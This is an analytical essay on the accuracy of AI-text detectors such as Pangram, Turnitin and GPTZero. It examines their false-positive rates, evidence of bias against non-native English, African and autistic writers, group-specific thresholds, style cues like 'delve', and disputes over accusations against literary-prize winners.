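### Whether the test authors resemble the people accused

Epoch AI tested the work of established authors. First-year students and people writing in a second language write differently, so detectors' error rates on their work need separate evidence. Reagle's responses and the admissions essays provide some of that evidence, because ordinary students and applicants wrote them. However, Isley and colleagues counted only essays that GPTZero classified as "AI written" with high confidence. A university that also acts on "mixed" or less confident verdicts would flag at least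 as many innocent writers.

All these human texts are also old, which is a more basic limitation. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test in which neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Among those from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Some of these flags may be false, but nobody can tell how many, because researchers may have used AI to write the abstracts.

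Requarth suspects that people have picked up habits from AI text by reading so much of it. If so, the false-positive rate could be higher for people writing today than for similar people in 2019, and tests on old text wouldn't show this. To find out, researchers would have to watch people write without AI now and run their writing through the detectors. Until someone does that on a large scale, the rates measured on old text are the best available estimates, but they may be too low.

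### Changing versions

Companies update their detectors often, sometimes without notice. Pangram released version 3.3 on 13 May 2026, 3.3.1 on 15 May and 3.3.2 on 18 May. Masrour and colleagues wrote that 3.3.2 might change up to 3% of predictions. That is far higher than the error rates the company reports, though many of the changes may have been small or may have corrected verdicts on AI text. Epoch AI tested 3.3.2 in June. Pangram released version 4 in July and planned to keep Pangram 3 available only until the end of September.

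The later versions seem to be at least as good at recognizing human writing, so changes between versions are a weak reason to think that detectors are less accurate than the tests suggest. The changes matter more to individuals, because a student appealing in October against a flag from May may be unable to have the same software check her essay again. Jabarian and Imas recommend regular public audits of detectors, like the stress tests regulators run on banks. Universities could also record the version and settings behind each accusation.

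### From an average to a single text

The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, argues against using accuracy figures to judge particular texts. She wrote it in October, after the writer Vauhini Vara accused the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing of using AI to generate the winning story, because she kept hearing people describe Pangram as extremely accurate. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts in a test that are correct, so it depends on the mix of human and AI texts. The university's detector with a 1% false-positive rate would be 97% accurate if half the essays were AI-written. If only 1% were, it would be 99% accurate, the same as software that never flagged anything, and about half its flags would be wrong.

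Pangram's home page, *AI Detector*, advertises "99.9%+ Accuracy". It also gives 99.7% as its accuracy on AI-generated samples, which doesn't measure how often the detector wrongly flags human writing. Bender criticises Pangram for publishing case studies that cover only misses or only false positives, which hides the trade-off between the two. The criticism is fair for those case studies, but the company's main figures for Pangram 4 include both rates.

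Bender is also suspicious of a case study that reports no false positives in 25,996 school essays, because perfect results often point to a flawed test. But the zero is not so surprising, since at the rate Pangram reports we would expect about one error in that many essays, and the chance of none would be roughly one in three. Her suggestion that test data may have leaked into the training data is harder to rule out from the company's own tests, so the scanned books and private essays are better evidence.

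Bender is right that an average over many texts can mislead people about one of them. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer (2026) says someone accused him of using AI after Pangram classified a 300-word section of his essay as 100% AI-written, with high confidence. DeBoer says that no model writes or edits anything he publishes. When he entered the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram classified all of it as human, also with high confidence, so at least one of the two results must be wrong.

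Accusers can also choose which passages to test. Very Fine Print estimates that Stephen King's published work would split into about 32,000 segments, and that Pangram would wrongly flag about three of them at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. Someone who tested every segment and published only those three results could make an innocent author look guilty.

Repeated flags are also weaker evidence than they seem. Requarth suggests that some combinations of genre, topic and style may lie close to the boundary between human and AI text. If a writer's usual writing fits one of these combinations, the same detector could flag it repeatedly, so a second flag would add little evidence to the first.

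An average is still useful when a teacher knows nothing else about an essay. If she picks one flagged essay at random from the 10,000, and the base rate is 10% and the false-positive rate 0.01%, she should be 99.9% confident that the flag is right. She should be less confident if the text is a poem, or if the student can show her convincing drafts.

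## Evidence of bias against non-native English writers

A low overall false-positive rate can hide a large gap between groups. If one student in nine is a non-native writer, a detector with an overall rate of 1% could be wrongly flagging 0.5% of native speakers' essays and 5% of non-native speakers' essays. The belief that detectors wrongly flag non-native writers at this rate, or a much higher one, comes mostly from one experiment in early 2023.

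### The Stanford experiment

For *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven widely used detectors on two sets of human-written essays. The first set contained 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The second contained 88 essays by American eighth-graders, usually aged 13 or 14, from a public dataset for research on automatic marking.

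On average, the seven detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. Al Ali and colleagues point out that even the best detector flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

Liang and colleagues suspected that vocabulary caused the false positives. The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, meaning their wording was more predictable. To test this, they asked ChatGPT to improve the word choices in the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's. The average false-positive rate fell from 61% to 12%, and all seven detectors still flagged only one essay. They then asked ChatGPT to simplify the word choices in the American essays, as if a non-native speaker had written them. The false-positive rate for those essays rose from 5% to 57%.

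The result for the TOEFL essays is the stronger evidence. ChatGPT had reworded the American essays, so the detectors may have been picking up its style as well as the simpler vocabulary. ChatGPT's style can't explain the TOEFL result, because the detectors flagged far fewer of those essays after ChatGPT had reworded them. The same essay was about five times as likely to be flagged when the student had written it unaided as when AI had improved it. Liang and colleagues call this a paradox, because non-native writers might need AI to avoid being accused of using it.

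Rewording also helped generated essays evade the detectors. They at first caught all 31 fake American college application essays that ChatGPT wrote, but the detection rate fell to 13% after a second prompt asked ChatGPT for more literary language. An admissions office using these detectors would have flagged most of the honest TOEFL writers and missed most applicants who used the second prompt.

The researchers also looked for the same pattern in the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity on average, meaning they were more predictable, even among papers with similar review ratings. This is much weaker evidence of bias, because the p-values (0.035 and 0.033) were only just below the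 usual cut-off of 0.05, and a difference in average perplexity doesn't show how many of those authors a detector would have flagged.

### What the comparison left open

Liang and colleagues described their work as a pilot study with small samples. A bigger problem is that the two groups of essays differed in more than the writers' first language. The TOEFL essays were written for an exam, while the American ones were schoolwork by young teenagers. People preparing for exams often learn stock openings and a fixed structure, which would make a native speaker's prose more predictable too.

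*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on detection in Russian, raises this as a general objection to research on detector bias. If detectors give higher scores to regimented writing, part of the gap between two groups may come from the conditions in which each group usually writes. The rewording experiment partly answers the objection for the TOEFL essays, because the task and the writer stayed the same while the vocabulary changed. But nobody gave native speakers the same exam questions, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to language alone.

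All 91 TOEFL essays were also under 150 words, as Adamson pointed out in *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*. Adamson is a scientist at Turnitin, which had an obvious reason to contest the finding, but detectors do make more mistakes on short texts.

Finally, most of the seven detectors ran on GPT-2, by then an old model. Liang and colleagues wrote that further research would have to establish whether the bias persisted with newer models. They nevertheless strongly cautioned against using detectors in education, particularly on non-native speakers' work. That advice was plainly right for the detectors they tested.

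### Limited vocabulary and grammatical errors

Al Ali and colleagues found that second-language writing in Czech is less predictable than native writing, whereas the usual explanation for the bias assumes it is more predictable. They compared 450 essays by non-native students of Czech with 450 essays of similar length by native schoolchildren, then ran the same analysis on Liang and colleagues' English essays. They measured entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower number again means more predictable text.

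| Language | Mean entropy, non-native writers | Mean entropy, native writers |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 3.48 | 3.19 |
| English | 2.50 | 2.99 |

Converted back into perplexity, these figures are roughly 32 for the non-native writers and 24 for the native writers in Czech, and roughly 12 and 20 in English. A detector that flagged predictable text would therefore tend to flag the native writers in Czech and the non-native writers in English.

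The reversal is possible because a learner's limited vocabulary makes her text more predictable, while her grammatical errors make it less so. Suppose a native speaker writes ten words that each have a probability of 0.3, which gives a perplexity of about 3.3. A learner picks more obvious words with a probability of 0.4 each, so her perplexity is 2.5. If she also misspells one of the ten, and that word's probability drops to 0.001, her perplexity rises to about 4.6, which is higher than the native speaker's.

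Czech words change their endings much more than English words do, so learners have more chances to make mistakes. Al Ali and colleagues think this is why errors had the larger effect in Czech and vocabulary had the larger effect in English. Their results for stronger students fit this explanation. Essays by proficient non-native writers had a mean entropy of 2.97, well below the main group's 3.48. Native speakers aged 16 to 18 had a slightly lower mean, 2.85, but with only 29 essays in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

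This suggests that perplexity detectors may harm careful learners most. When a student proofreads her essay thoroughly but keeps its plain vocabulary, it looks more machine-written because she has removed the errors that made it look human.

Al Ali and colleagues also tested three kinds of detector on the Czech essays: a simple classifier based on word frequencies, a neural network they trained themselves, and Plagramme, a commercial product. None was systematically biased against non-native writers. But the neural network flagged many essays in both main groups (33% of the non-native ones and 38% of the native ones). Plagramme, which is closer to what a university might buy, flagged 2% of the non-native writing and 1% of the native writing in samples of up to 100 essays.

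An earlier version of the neural network had seemed badly biased, flagging 48% of the non-native essays and 28% of the native ones. The gap came from a formatting difference. The native essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces, and the network treated this rare character as a sign of human writing. When the researchers replaced it with ordinary spaces, the network flagged 58% of the native essays. Anyone comparing collections of essays from different sources could mistake a formatting difference like this for bias against a group of people.

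### The same manuscripts before and after editing

Researchers can compare two versions of the same text instead of comparing different people. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim used 135,389 documents that non-native writers sent to Wordvice, an English editing company, between 2018 and 2025. Just over half were academic manuscripts, and more than a third were documents for admissions applications. Native-speaking editors had corrected the grammar and improved the wording without changing the meaning. Editing a document typically added or deleted text equal to about 17.5% of the original.

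The researchers ran 13 freely available detectors on both versions. On the unedited documents from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Much of this range comes from the choice of threshold. The researchers converted each detector's raw score to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the same threshold of 0.5 for every detector, flagging anything above it. One detector based on word probabilities gave these human-written documents an average score of 0.98 and flagged all of them. With a higher threshold, it might have flagged far fewer. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute rates depend on the threshold and consider the effects of editing better evidence.

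On the 104,752 documents from before ChatGPT, editing cut the share flagged by MAGE, a trained classifier, from 21.9% to 8.9%, but raised the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT from 24.7% to 30.1%. Heavier editing usually produced a larger change in the same direction, although the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in score changes.

Bringing a manuscript closer to native usage made one detector less likely to flag it and another more likely. A single mechanism that makes all detectors flag people with weaker English would not produce this pattern. A non-native writer therefore can't protect herself by paying for an editor unless she knows which detector the journal uses, and even that may not be enough.

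The study has no comparison group of native writers, so it does not show whether non-native writers get more false flags than native writers. It also did not include any of the leading commercial detectors. Jeong works at Wordvice, which has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited manuscripts, though that is unlikely to explain why the same edits had opposite effects.

### Later tests in English

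The Stanford study compared native and non-native speakers who had done different writing tasks. *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024) avoids this problem by using essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test that both groups take. Jiang, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE, and three colleagues trained their own detectors. These identified AI-generated essays with close to 100% accuracy and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

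This is good evidence that a detector doesn't have to be biased. But these detectors had an easier task than a commercial product, because they only had to handle answers to one kind of exam question and their developers had plenty of real answers from both groups. A university's detector has to handle lab reports, reflective essays and everything else students submit.

Turnitin responded to the Stanford study in 2023 with a comparison by Adamson, who sampled up to 2,000 texts for each combination of language background and text length. For texts of at least 300 words, the gap in false positive rates between native and non-native writers was small and not statistically significant. For texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap was larger and false positives exceeded the company's 1% target. Turnitin had already stopped scoring submissions under 300 words, so its customers would not see this problem,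 but customers of a detector that accepts single paragraphs might.

Turnitin (2024) repeated the test on about 9,000 essays and again found no significant difference with either its original model or the December 2023 replacement. If the essays were split about evenly between the groups, the newer model's true rates could still differ by around 0.4 percentage points in either direction, a meaningful difference when both measured rates were below 0.9%. Most of the second-language texts in Adamson's original test were short persuasive or informative pieces like school essays, because he had no comparable public collection of full-length university work by both groups.

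In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, Pratama (2025) tested three popular web detectors, GPTZero, ZeroGPT and the DetectGPT website, on 72 journal abstracts published by 2021. Thirty-six came from authors at institutions in five English-speaking countries, and 36 from authors in countries where English is neither an official language nor spoken by most people. Pratama counted any verdict other than "human" as a false positive and found no consistent gap between the groups. GPTZero made no mistakes, ZeroGPT wrongly flagged two more abstracts from the native group, and DetectGPT wrongly flagged three more from the non-native group.

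Pratama then had two AI models improve the readability of each abstract. GPTZero gave the AI-assisted versions higher scores on average when the authors were non-native speakers, and it rated 25% of their abstracts as 100% AI, compared with 11% of the native authors' abstracts. The other two detectors showed no significant difference. Pratama sees this as a clear bias in GPTZero. The result is worrying because non-native authors probably have more use for this kind of help.

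The statistical evidence is thin, however. The difference in average scores had a p-value of 0.036, and with three detectors tested, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one p-value that low even if none were biased. The test also counted each abstract twice, once for each AI model. Even if the difference is real, the models may have rewritten more of the non-native authors' sentences, so GPTZero's higher scores may partly reflect more AI-written text.

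An author's institution is only a rough guide to their first language. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, criticised another study for treating authors at American institutions as native speakers, when many grew up or trained elsewhere. The same criticism applies to Pratama's groups. Including some non-native authors in the native group would tend to make a real gap look smaller.

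Al Ali and colleagues provide the clearest independent evidence that the gap between native and non-native writers has persisted beyond the first generation of detectors. They ran Plagramme on the Stanford essays and found that it flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores had almost no relationship with the essays' perplexity, a measure of how predictable text is, so something else must have caused the difference. The cause could be the writers' English, the length of the essays or the exam format. Plagramme showed no significant bias in Czech.

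Pangram reports that its detector flagged 0.02% of second-language texts of at least 300 words, and no native ones, in the collections Turnitin used. In a larger set of 25,021 second-language texts, it reports flagging 0.032%, or about eight. It also reports no false positives on the 91 TOEFL essays. According to Pangram, GPTZero reports a false positive rate of 1.1% on those essays, or one essay, and classes another 6.6% as possible AI content.

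The TOEFL essay results are weak evidence for both companies. The essays have been public since 2023, so the detectors may have been trained on them. Even a detector that flagged none of the 91 essays could still wrongly flag about 3% of similar essays.

The main results on unaided English text look like this:

| Detector | Texts | Non-native writers' texts flagged | Native writers' texts flagged | Tested by |
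|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors, early 2023 | TOEFL and US school essays | 61% | 5% | Liang and colleagues |
| Plagramme | The same essays | 23% | 0% | Al Ali and colleagues |
| DetectGPT website | Journal abstracts | 36% | 28% | Pratama |
| ZeroGPT | Journal abstracts | 14% | 19% | Pratama |
| GPTZero | Journal abstracts | 0% | 0% | Pratama |
| Turnitin, first model | Essays from public collections | 1.35% | 1.30% | Turnitin |
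| Turnitin, December 2023 model | Essays from public collections | 0.86% | 0.87% | Turnitin |
| Pangram | Texts of 300+ words from the same collections | 0.02% | 0% | Pangram |

The results in the table can't be used as a ranking, because the texts differ and two of the testers were evaluating their own products. There are few independent tests of current commercial detectors on second-language English, and those in the table are small.

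Broader studies have produced conflicting results. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites work by Stowe and colleagues (2026) in which 16 detection systems labelled English learners' essays as machine-written more often than other essays. But *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors, found that four detectors gave nearly equal results for English learners and other students. *Who Writes What* (2025) found that the open-source classifier RADAR was a few percentage points less accurate for native speakers than for learners.

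The best products have such low error rates that any remaining bias is hard to measure. Researchers would need nearly 8,000 human-written texts from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true error rate of 0.1% for native speakers from 0.3% for non-native writers. That difference would triple the risk for non-native writers, but a study with a few hundred essays would almost certainly miss it.

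### Separate thresholds for each group

If a detector gives non-native writers higher scores, one possible remedy is to require a higher score before flagging them. *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* (Jang, Shi and Wang, 2021) describes a general method for this. It uses an existing classifier's scores, without retraining the classifier, to find a threshold for each group that balances fairness against accuracy. Jung and colleagues have proposed thresholds that adapt to groups of texts specifically for AI-text detection.

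Imagine a detector that, with a threshold of 0.80, wrongly flags 1% of native speakers and 5% of non-native writers. It catches generated essays equally well whoever submits them, because the wording comes from the model. A university could respond in several ways:

| Threshold | Native writers wrongly flagged | Non-native writers wrongly flagged | Generated essays from native speakers caught | Generated essays from non-native speakers caught |
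|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for everyone | 1% | 5% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.80 for native speakers, 0.95 for others | 1% | 1% | 92% | 75% |
| 0.95 for everyone | 0.1% | 1% | 75% | 75% |

Separate thresholds give honest students in both groups the same risk of a false flag, but make a non-native student who submits a generated essay less likely to be caught. Two students could also submit the same generated essay, both score 0.90, and face different consequences because of their first languages. Using the higher threshold for everyone avoids that, but it misses more cheating and still leaves non-native writers ten times as likely as native writers to be falsely flagged.

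The university would also have to know which group each student belongs to. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026), which applies group thresholds to faked images of faces, states that the system needs group labels both when it sets the thresholds and when it applies them. A university could ask students for their first language, but those planning to cheat would have a reason to lie. Guessing from names or nationality would be worse, since many people with foreign passports grew up speaking English. A website that screens anonymous comments has no reliable information about which group a commenter belongs to.

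The same paper tests a version that doesn't need labels. This version sorts the images into clusters with similar features and sets a threshold for each cluster. Applied to writing, this could mean a higher threshold for essays with simple vocabulary and frequent errors, which would also protect native speakers who write that way. But a student could ask a model to write like an intermediate learner of English, and the generated essay would then get the more lenient threshold.

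Even equal error rates wouldn't make flags equally reliable across groups, because reliability also depends on the share of each group's essays that are AI-generated. With a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, about 91% of flags would be right in a group where 10% of essays are generated, and 98% in a group where 30% are. When groups use AI at different rates, an imperfect detector generally can't equalise the false-positive rate, the detection rate and the reliability of flags all at once. *Amplifying, Not Learning* relates its impossibility result for AI-text detectors to theorems of this kind from 2017.

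Separate thresholds make the most sense when a detector is mediocre and the gap between the two groups is large and well measured, but a university with such a detector would usually do better to buy another one. If the false-positive rate is already close to zero for both groups, separate thresholds would prevent very few false accusations, and the university would still have to classify its students by language.

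### Which detectors the 2023 finding still describes

People still cite figures like those from Stanford as if they applied to detectors in general. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity* (2026), a review about medical students, reports a median false-positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native speakers across six experiments. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times more likely to be falsely accused over a single submission. A medical school shouldn't assume that its own detector has the same disparity. The 55.7% rate is about 65 times what Turnitin reports for its December 2023 model, and the gap would still be very large if Turnitin's figure were several times too low.

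The 2023 finding still holds for the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested, and it is a good reason for caution about similar ones, namely old classifiers built around GPT-2 and tools that flag predictable English. Premise 2 of the critics' argument is well supported for these tools in English, but the Czech results show that it doesn't necessarily extend to other languages.

As far as anyone has measured, the 61% false-positive rate does not apply to Turnitin on essays of at least 300 words, or to Pangram and GPTZero on English written without AI help. The evidence for Turnitin and Pangram comes mainly from the companies, and Pratama's test of GPTZero was small, so a modest bias remains possible, but a rate as high as 61% does not.

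Plagramme's 23% shows that a newer commercial detector can still do badly on short exam essays by non-native writers. The evidence is weakest for short texts in general, which include many of the application answers, discussion posts and comments that institutions now screen. A university could check its own detector by running it on essays its non-native students wrote before ChatGPT, if it has enough of them and they are about as long as the work it plans to screen.

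## Suspicion based on style, and other groups of writers

Many accusations begin when a reader thinks a text sounds like ChatGPT. The reader may then run a detector or just discard the text. Either way, the suspicion comes from a rule about style. Simple filters that search for particular words or phrases also rely on such rules.

Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that several features can make writing look machine-made to a detector: the word "delve", frequent em dashes, ideas grouped in threes, sentences that open with "notably" or "crucially", and questions that the writer immediately answers. Human writers do all of these things too. Callison-Burch said that detectors assess patterns across a whole piece, so a single dash or word doesn't necessarily mean that a bot was involved. People who check writing against a list of suspect words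 often don't consider the whole piece.

### What a single cue proves

It's tempting to reason that because models use a word a lot, a text containing it probably came from a model. But a cue is only good evidence if it is much rarer in what this kind of writer would produce unaided. What matters is the ratio of the two frequencies:

strength of a cue = share of AI texts that contain it ÷ share of human texts that contain it

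Suppose an investor gets 1,000 emails from American strangers and 1,000 from Nigerian ones, and AI wrote a fifth of the emails in each group. These numbers are invented.

| | American senders | Nigerian senders |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written emails with "delve" | 20 of 200 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Human-written emails with "delve" | 4 of 800 (0.5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Strength of the cue | 20 | 2 |
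| "Delve" emails that are AI-written | 20 of 24 (83%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

If the investor deletes every email with the word, he rejects 4 Americans and 40 Nigerians who wrote their own emails. He also lets through 180 of the 200 AI-written emails from each country. His rule doesn't mention nationality, and he may never find out that it wrongly rejects more Nigerians than Americans.

Adding more cues helps less when the same people tend to show them all. Suppose that lists of three also have a strength of 2 among the Nigerian senders. If the two cues were independent, their combined strength would be 4, and an email with both would have a 50% chance of being AI-written, up from 33% with one. But people whose schools taught formal English may have picked up both habits there. If most of those who write "delve" also like lists of three, the second cue adds very little.

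### The argument over "delve"

In April 2024 Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, posted on X that he had received a cold email proposing a new project and then noticed the word "delve" in it. He explained that he took the word as a sign of ChatGPT. Many Nigerians replied that it was an ordinary word in the English they had learned at school.

Both sides could be right, because models can overuse a word that is also common in Nigerian business English. The word would then be strong evidence of AI use from some senders and weak evidence from others. The replies gave good reason to doubt that one rule suits everyone, though personal testimony can't show how large the difference is.

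The writer marcusolang describes a similar experience in *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*. After he had worked for days on a proposal, the recipient asked him to rewrite it with "a more human touch" because it sounded a little like ChatGPT. He concedes that the recipient had a point, since he and language models both tend to write structured, balanced sentences.

Some writers now avoid the cues. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) quotes Alex Kirshner of Slate, who puts his work into Pangram before publishing and has rewritten sentences to pass the detector. If enough people do this, the cues will become rarer in human writing and so stronger evidence of AI use. That would make the rule more accurate on average, but the remaining mistakes would affect people who have never heard of it or who don't want to change how they write.

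### How well people recognise AI text

Most people are very bad at recognising AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-descriptions were written by a person or by AI. They were right 50–52% of the time, which is about chance. In other research it cites, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

Teachers may be slightly better. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes one in which 63 university lecturers judged excerpts resembling German theses. They recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. At face value, they misjudged 36% of the human texts, a far higher error rate than researchers have measured for the leading commercial detectors.

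Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found no significant difference between the ratings that 1,054 people gave to AI-generated and human-written news. This evidence is weaker than it looks because about 98% of the items were AI-generated, which left little human writing for comparison, and they came from old models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The published numbers also conflict, because 1,054 people who each judged at least five items would have made over 5,000 judgments, but the paper reports 2,318. It also reports that accuracy fell after about 30 items in a row, which is plausible and would put students at a disadvantage if a teacher read their work last.

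People who often use AI for their own writing are much better at this. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge 300 articles in five batches of 60. Half the articles came from American publications such as National Geographic. A model had written the other half from the same titles and subtitles. On the first batch, the two kinds of reader did very differently:

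| Readers | AI articles caught | Human articles flagged | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who didn't use AI for writing | 57% | 52% | 4.0 |
| Five who often did | 93% | 4% | 4.4 |

The non-experts were almost as confident as the experts, although their accuracy was close to chance. The experts also judged the other four batches, and their majority vote was correct for 299 of the 300 articles. The one error was an AI-generated article that they judged to be human-written.

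The non-experts tended to treat any "fancy" or rare word as a sign of AI, and also a neutral tone. The experts knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and also looked for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. This suggests that inexperienced readers are more likely than experienced ones to wrongly suspect someone who has worked hard to acquire a large formal vocabulary.

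Relying on word choice was risky even for experts. The expert who relied on it most had never used Claude, and in the batch with Claude's articles, flagged 30% of the human articles and missed 20% of the AI ones. In the last batch, where the AI articles were written to look human, a second expert flagged 23% of the human articles and a third missed every AI article. The majority vote of the five experts corrected these errors, but few people accused of using AI are judged by a panel of experts.

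All nine expert readers were native English speakers, and Russell and colleagues took all the human-written articles from American publications. Nobody knows whether these readers would be as accurate in judging the work of a Nigerian essayist or a Korean student.

Literary training also affects how readers react to AI text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with postgraduate training in creative writing tended to like passages less when the AI detector Pangram scored them as more likely to be AI, partly because of clichés. Other college-educated readers showed no such tendency. Further training can also make a model's text harder to detect. Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from models given only instructions and examples, but 3% of those from models with further training.

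### The Caine Prize dispute

In October 2026, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a writer from Zimbabwe, came under suspicion because of both his style and a detector's score. He had just won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter". In The Atlantic, Vauhini Vara wrote that the story's narrator "has all the personality of a chatbot" and that the detector Pangram flagged the whole story except an excerpt from another author's poem, according to ABC News' *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026).

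Kundizeza replied that the story was entirely his own work and drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic collapse. He suggested that the technology is biased against people who write about their own cultures. He also said that differences from his earlier work were not suspicious, because a writer can change style or improve a great deal in five years.

The Caine Prize trustees announced on 11 November that the award stands. Their review included interviews with the author, the judges and the story's first publisher, and an independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of the author's drafts. The review found four drafts, up to 27 hours of writing and editing, and no evidence of generative AI. The prize's own interim director led the review, so it was not fully independent. Drafts and timestamps can't prove where every sentence came from but, unlike a detector's average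 error rate, they are evidence about this particular story.

The Atlantic defended the article by pointing out that Pangram had classified the stories of all 25 previous winners as 100% human, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). This is good evidence that Pangram doesn't flag African literary fiction in general, but much weaker evidence against Kundizeza, whose defense requires Pangram to have made only one mistake. A detector that wrongly flagged 10% of such stories would still have about a 7% chance of passing all 25, and those stories may have been in Pangram's training data.

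The Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir had won the Caribbean section of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize when readers began to post features of his story's style that they thought resembled AI writing. The organisers examined drafts, notes and timestamped documents, cleared him and named him the overall winner, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize, called the treatment of writers like him racism. NPR noted that all the authors accused in the year's literary-prize scandals were nonwhite. The Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien also denied using AI, but the organisers of the Prix Goncourt investigated and dropped his book from their longlist.

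### Careful African English and the Pan-African Review

Timi Olagunju has argued that detectors are biased against African writers because their education encourages careful, grammatically correct English. *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* (Pan-African Review, August 2026) makes this case in detail. Schools in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and other former British colonies taught correctness, formal composition and structure, and people keep those habits when they move abroad. An American editor may then find their prose oddly formal.

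The article responds to the case of Jerry Falade, a Nigerian writer in the US. His first novel had reportedly attracted an offer of more than $2 million when his agents withdrew it, saying they could no longer authenticate how it had developed. Falade denies using AI to write it. According to the article, publishers may investigate, but they shouldn't punish anyone solely because of a detector score, a suspicious word or prose that seems too polished.

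Some of its examples may make writing look less like AI text. It mentions that a Nigerian might write "whilst", "amongst" or "kindly" where an American would write "while", "among" or "please". If models seldom use the first three words unless someone asks for British or Nigerian English, those words are evidence of a human author. Formal African English could resemble AI text in sentence structure but differ from it in vocabulary, and only a test on real writing can show which affects a detector's result more.

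The blogger Cremieux ran such a test with Pangram on articles from the Pan-African Review. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, reports that Pangram flagged none of the 150 articles from before 2024. The share of flagged articles rose a little in 2024 and steeply in 2025 and 2026. Pangram also classified Olagunju's article as 100% AI-generated.

The 150 older articles are strong evidence that Pangram does not habitually mistake the magazine's formal English for AI. If it wrongly flagged even 10% of this kind of writing, the chance of no flags among them would be about one in seven million. A smaller bias is still possible, because the result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 2%. The sample also covers only published articles from one magazine, not short stories or students' essays, and other detectors may do worse.

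A style that African schools have taught for generations does not easily explain the later rise, since the magazine's older articles presumably had that style too. Growing use of AI is a more likely explanation, though some of the flagged writers may only have had a model polish their English. The flag on Olagunju's article is weaker evidence against his argument, because it matters only if the detector is accurate for writers like him, which he disputes.

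The result would mean less if Pangram had trained on the old articles. Cremieux asked the company's chief executive, Max Spero, who said it had not. Outsiders can't easily check this, and copies of the articles on other websites could have entered the training data unnoticed. Whitcomb ran two of his own unpublished novels, written years before ChatGPT, through Pangram and got no flags, but this tests only one author's writing. Unpublished essays by African students from before 2022 would make a better test.

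### Autistic writers

Autistic people have described similar accusations. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, by Summer Chambers and Matthew Kelley, mentions a professor accused of using AI to write emails and a student who thought her "formulaic" style might have led to a false accusation. Chambers and Kelley tested whether a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 text would misclassify autistic people's writing. They ran it on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums with similarly long, personal posts.

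The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts by likely-autistic authors and 1.5% of the others. After adjustment for length, predictability and several other features, the odds of a flag were about 25% higher for the first group (an odds ratio of about 1.25). Chambers and Kelley then cut about 33,000 of the longer posts to exactly 300 words. At that length, the detector flagged 1.7% of the first group's posts and 1.2% of the others, and the adjusted odds ratio was close to 1.5.

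The difference justifies a better study, but it amounts to only four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts and comes from a single old detector. A similar classifier flagged almost every human passage in Jabarian and Imas's test, so results from this kind of software vary widely with the material and are weak evidence of how current products perform.

Chambers and Kelley also had to infer who was autistic from which forum they posted on. Some people on the autism forums are not autistic and some on the general forums are, which would tend to make a real gap look smaller. But the forums also differ in topic, which could create a gap unrelated to autism. Predictable wording is an unlikely cause, because posts from the autism forums were slightly less predictable on average.

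### Black students and unequal checking

Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this about twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. These figures are self-reported and can't show whether detectors make more mistakes on Black students' writing or teachers suspect those students more readily.

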